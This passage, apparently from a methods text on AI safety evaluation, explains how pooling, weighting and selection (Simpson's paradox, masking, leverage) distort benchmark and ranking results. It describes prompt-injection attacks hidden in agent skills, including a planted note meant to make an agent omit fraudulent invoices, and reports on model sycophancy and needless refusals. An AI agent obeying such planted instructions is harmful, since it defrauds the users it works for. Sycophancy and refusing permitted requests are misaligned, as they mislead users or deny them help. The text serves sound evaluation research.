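The mix of requests differs most obviously in real use, because users decide what to ask. Suppose a company offers one model to the public and another to vetted security researchers. The second model will receive a much larger share of requests about hacking, so a higher overall failure rate would be weak evidence that it handles any given request worse. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem before release by having a new model respond to conversations that users had with an older one. After release, the new model may attract different users, so a change in its failure rate can reflect a change in requests.

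Red teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model misbehave, creates a similar problem. Testers who see a model refuse nearly every ordinary request may switch to harder attacks. This is one way B in the example could have received nine times as many adversarial prompts as A. Dividing successful attacks by all attempts would then penalise B for refusing the ordinary requests. Testers can still use adaptive attacks to find weaknesses, but a fair comparison requires them to try the attacks they find on both models.

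Excluding responses can change the mix of categories even in a fixed benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 on their own and inside three scaffolds. Four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The scoring program could not read 3.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers with ReAct, compared with 1.0% without ReAct. ReAct lowered Gemini's safety rate by 1.6 percentage points if the unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

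Neither figure cleanly measures the scaffold's effect. Because of a configuration error, Gringras limited responses inside scaffolds to half the planned length, and some of Gemini's answers probably ended before reaching a conclusion. Leaving these answers out discards the questions on which Gemini reasoned at greatest length, while counting them as unsafe treats the effect of the tester's limit as unsafe behavior by the model. Rerunning those questions with the planned limit would be better than either approach.

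### A reversal in published scores

The same study's figures contain a reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Without a scaffold, Gemini gave a safe answer to 93.5% of its multiple-choice questions, compared with 84.5% for Opus. But Gemini's total leaves out sycophancy. The provider had answered those questions with an older Gemini model, so Gringras excluded the results. Opus's total includes 500 sycophancy questions, on which Opus scored 49%.

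Removing those 500 questions raises Opus's rate to about 95.5%, two points above Gemini's. Opus also seems to have been ahead on each of the two remaining benchmarks. In a smaller run with 300 questions from each, Opus scored 96.3% on BBQ, the test of social bias, and Gemini scored 93.7%. On TruthfulQA, Opus scored 98.3% and Gemini 92.7%. Gemini therefore had the higher pooled rate but trailed on every multiple-choice benchmark that both models answered.

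This is an extreme form of Simpson's paradox, in which the hardest category makes up almost a quarter of one model's questions and none of the other's. Standardisation cannot give Gemini a score on the mix of all three benchmarks because Gemini has no sycophancy rate, so the models can be compared only on the two benchmarks they share. *Safety Under Scaffolding* labels the missing data clearly, but a reader who ranked the models by their totals would put them in the wrong order for the questions they have in common.

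### What to adjust for

Simpson's patients and playing cards have identical counts, but one example calls for the pooled figure and the other for the category figures. The counts alone therefore can't determine which to use, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014). The choice depends on what caused what. A patient's sex comes before the treatment and can affect both who receives it and who survives. The dirt on the cards came later, because their colours and pictures attracted the baby.

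A reasonable starting rule for a safety evaluation is to adjust for whatever was fixed before the model acted, including the harm category, language and wording of the request and any attack added to it. The reason is Pearl's version of the equal-weights result. An action that lowers the failure rate in every subgroup must lower the overall rate, provided that it does not change how many cases belong to each subgroup. Replacing one model with another cannot change the harm category of a request already sent, but it can easily change how long the conversation continues, whether the user has to repeat the request, or whether the model finishes the task.

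Evaluators should not automatically adjust for those later events. Suppose two agents face the same 100 tasks, each with a hidden attack. Agent C finishes 80 tasks and carries out the attack in 20 of them. Agent D often notices the tampering and stops, so it finishes only 50 tasks and carries out the attack in 15. Neither agent carries out an attack in a task it leaves unfinished. D is safer across all 100 tasks, with an attack rate of 15% compared with C's 20%, but it looks worse among finished tasks, at 30% compared with 25%. Counting only finished tasks leaves out the cases in which D avoided harm by stopping.

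The rule about timing can fail in live use, where a model's reputation can affect who uses it, so even the harm category may partly be a consequence of the model. If a strict model drives attackers away, standardising to a common mix would hide this benefit. The pooled rate is therefore the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many unsafe responses the whole service will produce. The standardised rate is better for choosing which model should answer a given set of requests.

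### Rates among completed tasks

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports attack rates for all tasks and for completed tasks only. The tested agents use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of work. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is hidden in the skill or the files around it. In one case, an agent checking invoices finds a planted note saying that certain mismatched bank details are left over from a bank migration. The note is meant to make the agent leave fraudulent invoices out of its report. A program then checks the agent's output for the intended harm.

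The benchmark has 155 such cases, and the researchers ran all of them on nine combinations of an agent program and a model. The overall comparison therefore satisfies the equal-weights condition, but the comparison among completed tasks does not, because each system completed a different set. The last column in this table is calculated from the published counts.

| System | Attacks succeeding in all cases | In completed tasks | In other cases |
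|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 75 of 155 (48.4%) | 24 of 61 (39.3%) | 51 of 94 (54.3%) |
| Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 | 52 of 155 (33.5%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 40 of 128 (31.3%) |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 52 of 155 (33.5%) | 23 of 58 (39.7%) | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |

Gemini CLI has by far the highest attack rate across all cases but the lowest among completed tasks. The other two systems show a pattern like the one in Simpson's medical example. Codex with MiniMax has a higher attack rate than Claude Code both in completed tasks and in the other cases, yet their overall rates are the same. This happens because attacks succeeded more often in completed tasks for both systems, and Claude Code completed more than twice as many. The differences within each column could be due to chance, especially with only 27 completed tasks for Codex, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic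 well but is poor evidence that either system is safer.

There are good reasons to treat task completion as a consequence of the attack. Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 60 of the cases, and the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 50.0% without the attacks to 31.7% with them. Some attacks make completion less likely because they succeed. For example, an agent manipulated into leaving fraudulent invoices out of its report has also done the job wrong.

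This selection effect is strong in the 25 cases that use misleading context. Attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 16 of them. Codex completed seven of the 25 tasks, including only two of those where the attack succeeded. A rate computed only on completed tasks therefore leaves out 14 of the 16 successful attacks. It can also leave out successful defences. In at least one case, the provider's safety filter stopped GPT-5.5 before it had produced anything, so the attack failed and the task remained unfinished.

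The rate across all 155 cases is therefore the better basis for comparing how well the systems resist attack. However, an agent that can't do the work may also be unable to carry out the attack. Codex with MiniMax completed only 17% of its tasks, which may partly explain its low overall attack rate. The rate among completed tasks is also useful to users. Someone who receives what looks like finished work from Codex with GLM-5.1 might want to know that the agent carried out the attacker's instructions in 30 of its 56 completed tasks. Reporting both rates with the completion rate would serve both purposes.

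### Opposite effects that cancel out

A pooled figure can also mislead without a reversal. In cancellation, a change makes some models safer and others less safe, and the average effect is close to zero. In masking, one group's gains outweigh another's losses, so the average improves while the second group becomes less safe. Both can happen even when every model answers the same prompts, so the equal-weights proof does not rule them out.

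The clearest example of effects cancelling out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* involves map-reduce, the scaffold that splits each question into smaller ones for copies of the model to answer and then merges the results. The table shows the share of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's stated opinion.

| Model | Without a scaffold | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
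| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The scaffold reduced Opus's resistance to sycophancy by about a third and almost tripled Llama's, but a developer who read only the bottom row would conclude that it had no effect. With about 500 questions per model, both changes are far too large to be chance. Opus also fell from the most resistant of the five models without the scaffold to third with it.

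To find an explanation, Gringras checked whether the smaller questions that the models wrote repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Sycophancy was 4.3 points lower with the scaffold than without it when the questions left these details out, and 6.2 points higher when they included them. The two effects again nearly cancel. Opus repeated such details in about half of cases and Llama in about a quarter, which fits the direction of their overall changes.

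This second split has the same problem as splitting by completed tasks. The models wrote the smaller questions themselves, so the two groups may contain different kinds of item. A model might repeat the user's politics mainly when a question is about politics, where it would have been more sycophantic anyway, so Gringras does not treat the comparison as evidence of cause. An experiment could test for cause by adding or removing the details while keeping the rest of each smaller question the same.

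The pooled result across benchmarks is an example of masking. Map-reduce lowered the average safety rate by 7.3 points, but this combines falls of about 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, almost no change on sycophancy, and a rise of about 8 on refusal. The rise on refusal is also mixed. Three quarters of the refusal prompts are requests that a model should answer, so a model can improve its score by refusing less. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's rate of refusing unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

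Some of these effects come from the benchmarks' multiple-choice format. Map-reduce usually removes the answer options before passing smaller questions to copies of the model. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama recovered nothing. Someone using this scaffold for open-ended questions might therefore see a smaller effect than the pooled 7.3 points.

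### How reliable the composite is

The study's estimate of composite reliability measures how much results like these undermine a single score. It treats the scaffolds and benchmarks as samples from larger sets and asks how much of the variation in models' average scores would persist with a different sample. With four scaffold settings (counting no scaffold as one) and four benchmarks, the coefficient is

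$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{ms}^2/4+\sigma_{mb}^2/4+\sigma_{msb}^2/16}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' general levels of safety. The other terms are the variances of effects specific to a pairing of model and scaffold, a pairing of model and benchmark, or a combination of all three. If every scaffold and benchmark affected all models equally, these other terms would be zero and $G$ would be 1. If the models did not differ in general safety, $G$ would be 0.

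The estimate of 0.25 given earlier has a wide interval, from 0 to 0.88, mainly because the calculation uses only five models. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was zero with the faulty records included. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of scaffolds would raise the projected value only to 0.51. Gringras concludes that the composite should not determine whether a developer releases a model. The data support that caution, but a larger set of models could produce a much higher estimate.

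### A study that claims the paradox

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, say that their findings align with Simpson's paradox. They trained three small open models to avoid gender bias and measured the effect on other kinds of bias. For each of 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, they paired the correct answer with each wrong answer and trained the models to prefer the correct one. They then tested the models on BBQ's other topics, such as age, religion and physical appearance.

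Half of BBQ's questions describe two people without saying which of them did something, so the correct answer is that the text does not say. The other half add the missing information, so the correct answer is one of the two people. On physical appearance, the training had opposite effects on these two kinds of question:

| Model | Accuracy when the text leaves the answer open | When the text settles it | All questions answered |
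|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 67.9% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.6% |

This is masking, not Simpson's paradox. In a reversal, accuracy on both kinds of question would have moved in one direction and total accuracy in the other. Here accuracy improved on one kind and got worse on the other, and the change in the total lies between them. No reversal occurs anywhere in the study, because for every topic and every model, accuracy rose both in total and on the questions that the text settles. The two problems have different remedies. Giving both versions of a model the same mix of questions would prevent a reversal, but it would leave this result almost unchanged, since BBQ already has equal numbers of each kind.

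The mix did shift slightly for Mistral, because the study calculated accuracy only over questions that the model answered in the required format. Mistral did this for 1,471 of the 1,576 questions on physical appearance before training and 1,575 after. Counting the unusable answers as wrong increases the total gain from 6.4 points to 11.0 and reduces the loss on open questions from 11.0 points to 7.6, but neither result changes direction. The study's tables contain some errors elsewhere, including an impossible p-value of 1.611, but the accuracies for physical appearance match the published response counts.

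The training may have made the models more willing to name a person when the question concerned someone's appearance, which would help when the text settles the answer and hurt when it does not. This would be consistent with another result from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where a scaffold that used a second copy of the model as a critic had the opposite effect. Average accuracy on BBQ rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the text left the answer open but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the text settled it. In both studies, total accuracy does not separate guessing without evidence from failing to use the evidence provided.

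It is less clear that the gender training made the models more prejudiced about appearance. Paraschou and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so the additional wrong answers could have favoured the stereotype, opposed it, or been evenly split. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about bias from learning BBQ's format. But an employer who uses one of these models to compare job applicants will often have text that doesn't settle who is more capable, so the first column is the relevant one, and all three models got worse on it.

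## Leverage: how far a few prompts, categories or models move a result

A benchmark can contain thousands of prompts and still give a result that depends on a few of them. The leverage of an observation is how far it could move the result, and its influence is how far it actually does. A category that makes up half of a score has high leverage, but if the model fails on it at the same rate as on everything else, removing it doesn't change the score.

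### Leverage in an average and in a fitted line

Every average failure rate has the form $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the rate in category $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If $r_k$ went from 0% to 100%, $R$ would rise by $w_k$, so a category's leverage is simply its weight. If an evaluator drops the category and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the average changes by

$$R_{(-k)}-R=\frac{w_k}{1-w_k}\,(R-r_k).$$

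In a category average over $G$ categories, every weight is $1/G$, and the change is

$$R_{(-k)}-R=\frac{R-r_k}{G-1}.$$

Suppose seven categories have an average failure rate of 10%. Dropping a category with a 40% rate lowers the average by five points, and dropping one with a 10% rate has no effect. With 44 categories, as in SORRY-Bench, and the same 10% average, dropping a category with a 40% rate lowers the average by only 0.7 points.

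Leverage matters in a different way when researchers fit a line through several models' results. For a model with value $x_i$ on the horizontal axis, it is

$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}},\qquad S_{xx}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar x)^2 .$$

The leverages of all $n$ models add up to 2, so with 50 models the average is 0.04. A model's leverage depends only on how far it is from the others horizontally. Its influence on the slope $\hat\beta$ also depends on its residual $e_i$, the vertical distance from the line:

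$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(-i)}=\frac{(x_i-\bar x)\,e_i}{S_{xx}\,(1-h_i)} .$$

A model with an extreme $x_i$ therefore has no influence on the slope if it falls exactly on the line through the others.

### HarmBench under three groupings

How far one category can move a HarmBench result depends on how the prompts are grouped. The HarmBench audit counts 398 usable prompts, which divide into either seven topics or three types of request (standard, contextual and copyright).

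| Weight in the score | Item average | Average over three types | Average over seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 copyright prompts | 25% | 33% | 14% |
| One copyright prompt | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.14% |
| One general-harm prompt | 0.25% | 0.17% or 0.34%, depending on its type | 0.65% |

In the average over topics, one general-harm prompt counts about 4.5 times as much as one copyright prompt, because general harm has 22 prompts and copyright has 100.

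These weights can determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A fails on 60% of the copyright prompts and 10% of the others, while model B fails on 20% of every kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Item average | 22.6% | 20% |
| Average over three types | 26.7% | 20% |
| Average over seven topics | 17.1% | 20% |

Model A is safer by the last average and less safe by the other two, although neither model's responses have changed.

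The weight on copyright also determines how much of the score depends on a stricter test. For most HarmBench prompts, Mazeika and colleagues count a response as harmful if the model clearly tries to fulfill the request, so malicious code counts even if it contains errors. For copyright prompts, a program compares the response with the original text and counts only actual reproduction. They chose the stricter test because it is hard to tell an attempt to copy a text from a work inspired by it.

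How prompts are divided into topics also affects an average over topics. Mazeika and colleagues put encouraging self-harm under harassment, which has 25 prompts, and encouraging suicide under illegal activities, which has 63. A self-harm prompt therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a suicide prompt. They also combine illegal drugs with chemical and biological weapons. Separating these would create an eighth topic and raise the combined weight of drugs and weapons from 14% to 25%. The researchers based the topics on AI companies' usage policies and on research into misuse, which is a sensible way to cover the subject but was not meant to set how much each prompt should count.

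### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied the same difficulty since the 1930s, because they often have data only for areas whose borders someone else drew. They call it the modifiable areal unit problem. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) illustrates it with averages for Washington, D.C., from the 2000 census.

| Areas | Number | Average share non-white | Average share aged 65 or over |
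|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| Census block groups | 433 | 71.8% | 13.1% |
| Census tracts | 188 | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Zip codes | 27 | 56.1% | 11.5% |

The residents are the same in every row. The averages differ because each area counts equally, however many people live there, just as each topic counts equally in a category average. Weighting the areas by population would give the city's figure in every row.

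Wong separates the scale effect, which comes from merging small areas or splitting large ones, from the zoning effect, which comes from drawing different borders. In HarmBench, splitting drugs from weapons would change the scale, while moving the self-harm prompts from harassment to illegal activities would change the zoning.

Merging areas also changes correlations, usually by strengthening them. In Washington, the correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across block groups and 0.32 across the larger tracts. Robinson also found a stronger correlation after replacing states with census divisions.

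According to Wong, some geographers deny that this is a problem, because different processes operate at different scales and so the results should differ. Their argument partly applies to safety benchmarks. A developer who wants to know whether long scenarios fool a model needs rates for the three types of request, and one who wants to know whether it helps hackers needs rates by topic. But this is a reason to report the rates separately, not to give each group the same weight in an average.

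Wong finds no general solution and recommends reporting the range of results from different groupings. For failure rates, this range is limited because any weighted average lies between the lowest and highest category rates. Model A's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how much weight the copyright category gets.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Single observations can also decide a ranking. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the response they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order of the models.

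The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a score $\theta$ and sets the chance that users prefer model $i$ to model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. The researchers instead estimate how removing each vote on its own would change the gap between two models' scores, using a straight-line approximation. They then remove the votes that do most to close the gap and recalculate all the scores exactly. A reversal found this way is therefore certain, but the method can miss others.

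Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those votes, the second-ranked version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large influence on scores. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score about 19 times as much as a win would, because the result differs from the prediction by 0.95 instead of 0.05.

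| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, for models with web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged responses to 80 carefully written questions. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so the top two scores may be further apart. They found that fragility depends on this gap. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile even when it doesn't rely on crowdsourced opinions.

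The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were close to tied, so their order was a poor reason to choose one over the other. It does not show that losing two random votes would probably change the leader, because the researchers searched for the two most damaging votes. There may be equally odd votes that favoured the other model. The rankings, which for the GPT-4 versions date from 2024 or earlier, are also based on preference, and users may prefer a response that a safety judge would mark as unsafe.

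### Applying the check to failure rates

For plain failure rates, an evaluator can do the same check by hand. Suppose two models respond to the same $n$ prompts, only the first fails on $b$ of them, and only the second fails on $c$, with $b > c$. Removing $b-c$ of the prompts on which only the first model failed makes the two tie. The removed prompts are a fraction $(b-c)/n$ of the total, which equals the difference between the models' failure rates. If the rates differ by half a percentage point, removing half a percent of the prompts can therefore erase the difference.

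In a test of 313 harmful queries by Angell and colleagues, with one response per query, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to five queries and Phi-4 to three. Removing two queries would make them equal. If $b$ is the number of queries where only Llama responded harmfully and $c$ the number where only Phi-4 did, then $b-c$ is two and $b+c$ is at least two. When two models truly fail equally often, the typical size of $b-c$ is about $\sqrt{b+c}$, so a difference of two is at most 1.4 times its typical size by chance. This is weak evidence of a real difference. The much larger gap after 10,000 tries per query is better evidence.

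In an average of category scores, prompts in the smallest categories usually have the most influence. In HarmBench's average over seven topics, changing two responses to general-harm prompts is enough to erase a one-point lead, whereas it would take seven changed responses to copyright prompts.

### How few long tasks supported a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited measure of capability that depends on relatively few tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR gives priority to measuring models when the results will inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. It fits a curve to each model's results:

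$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a human eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The changes raised some models' results and lowered others'.

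| Model | Horizon with the old suite | With the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, and the added long tasks narrowed those margins. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But progress looked faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR used slightly different sets of models for the two figures. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two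 suites measure slightly different quantities, and part of the change comes from that difference rather than from error or faster progress.

In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that an even smaller group of tasks, the five in RE-Bench, had a large effect on one model's horizon. About 15% of all the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

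Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does particularly well on similar optimisation problems, so the higher figure may be legitimate. METR therefore uses the difference to show how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Its published margins of error already account for the choice of tasks, and often range from half the estimate to double it.

### Easy tasks that lower the score

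Surprisingly, more successes on very short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because the formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If the curve passes through a 70% chance of success at four hours, it reaches 50% at about 16 hours with $\beta=0.6$ and at about nine hours with $\beta=1$. Failures on tasks that take minutes can therefore raise the estimate of how well a model does on tasks that take half a day.

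This has less effect on models whose horizons are well within the range of the tasks. For Opus 4.6, few long-task results constrained the curve, since no task was over 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The remedy was to add observations from longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

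### One family of models

Correlations across models can depend heavily on one developer. Suppose nine developers each contribute one model. The models refuse 60%, 70% or 80% of harmful requests and 10%, 20% or 30% of harmless ones, with one model for each combination. The two refusal rates are then uncorrelated. If a tenth developer adds three versions of a model, each of which refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones, the correlation rises to 0.70.

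| Models included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.70 |
| Without one strict version | 0.63 |
| Without two strict versions | 0.48 |
| Without all three | 0 |

A correlation of 0.70 across 12 models would be statistically significant if the models were independent, but this one depends entirely on three strict versions of a model from one developer. Leaving out one model at a time would not reveal this, because when one strict version is removed, the other two keep the line in almost the same place. Each has a leverage of only 0.26, compared with an average of 0.17. The dependence shows only when the researcher leaves out the whole family. Averaging the three versions into a single point would not be enough, since the correlation would still be 0.48 and depend entirely on that developer.

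Collections of models often draw heavily on one developer. Of the 81 models that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 21 came from OpenAI. Even one unusual model can move a result, as Airavata 7B did in Al Hasan and Biswas's study.

An influential model family can still be informative. A developer's unusually strict models may be the best available evidence about what strictness does, particularly if other developers' models are all alike. But that evidence comes from one developer's training methods, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a general pattern among 12 models.

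### When a small category should count for more

An evaluator may want some categories to have high leverage. Helping someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than writing an insult, so a score that weighted the two only by how often people ask for them would be a poor guide to harm. To estimate total expected harm, an evaluator should weight each category in proportion to the frequency of its requests multiplied by the severity of a failure.

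Suppose one request in 100 asks for an insult and one in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, and a failure on the second is 10,000 times as harmful. The weapons category should then get ten times the weight of the insults category, even though its requests are a thousand times rarer. Dropping the weapons category could change the result a great deal, but that is not a reason to give it less weight.

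The difficulty is that a heavily weighted category needs a precise failure rate. If prompts are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the number of prompts in category $k$. For a fixed total number of prompts, the variance is smallest when $m_k$ is proportional to $w_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$. A category with three times the weight should therefore get three times as many prompts if its failure rate is similar.

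An equal-weight average over HarmBench's topics does not follow this rule. If a model fails on 10% of the prompts in every topic, general harm and harassment together contribute 54% of the average's variance, although they have only 47 of the 398 prompts. The loss of precision is fairly small, with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of the 1.5 that equal-sized topics would give. The loss would be much larger if an evaluator gave general harm most of the weight without adding prompts.

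For the most severe harms, a separate limit, like those in the Chinese standard, may be better than a large weight, especially since the weights are usually based on guesses about severity.

### Checking whether a weight is intended

A leave-one-group-out check repeats the analysis, each time leaving out one category, prompt family or developer. If one omission changes the conclusion, readers should know which. The check measures how much a group influences the result, not whether that influence is justified. Omitting a weapons category that was weighted heavily on purpose could change the result as much as omitting a general-harm category that was weighted heavily by accident.

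The check can also miss a problem with the grouping itself. In the earlier HarmBench example, model A's average over seven topics was 17.1%, compared with 20% for model B. Leaving out copyright lowers A's average to 10%, and leaving out any other topic raises it to 18.3%. Model A stays ahead in all seven checks, but it falls behind if the evaluator averages over items or over the three types of request instead.

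A better check here is to calculate the weight at which the order changes. If copyright has weight $w$ and all other prompts share the rest, A's failure rate is $(10+50w)\%$, which equals B's 20% when $w$ is 0.2. Readers should therefore prefer A if they think copyright deserves less than a fifth of a safety score, and B if they think it deserves more. They still have to decide how much copyright matters.

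Evaluators also need to publish the weights they used, as METR does for its time horizons. METR's suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one. It would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same amount if all families did. METR found that removing the weighting changed the estimates by less than 10%.

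METR also used task families to choose between curves. It fitted each curve without one family, predicted the model's results on that family, and repeated this for each of the others. The curve that predicted best had the same steepness for every model, and it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Leaving out families can therefore test the formula that turns results into a score, as well as how much the score depends on particular tasks.

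For a safety benchmark, the most useful figures to publish would be the weight of each category and of a single prompt within it, with a reason for any large differences. A reader who learns that one general-harm prompt counts as much as 4.5 copyright prompts can then ask whether the evaluator intended this. Setting the weights before seeing the results would help, because an evaluator who already knows the scores can choose defensible weights that favour a particular model.
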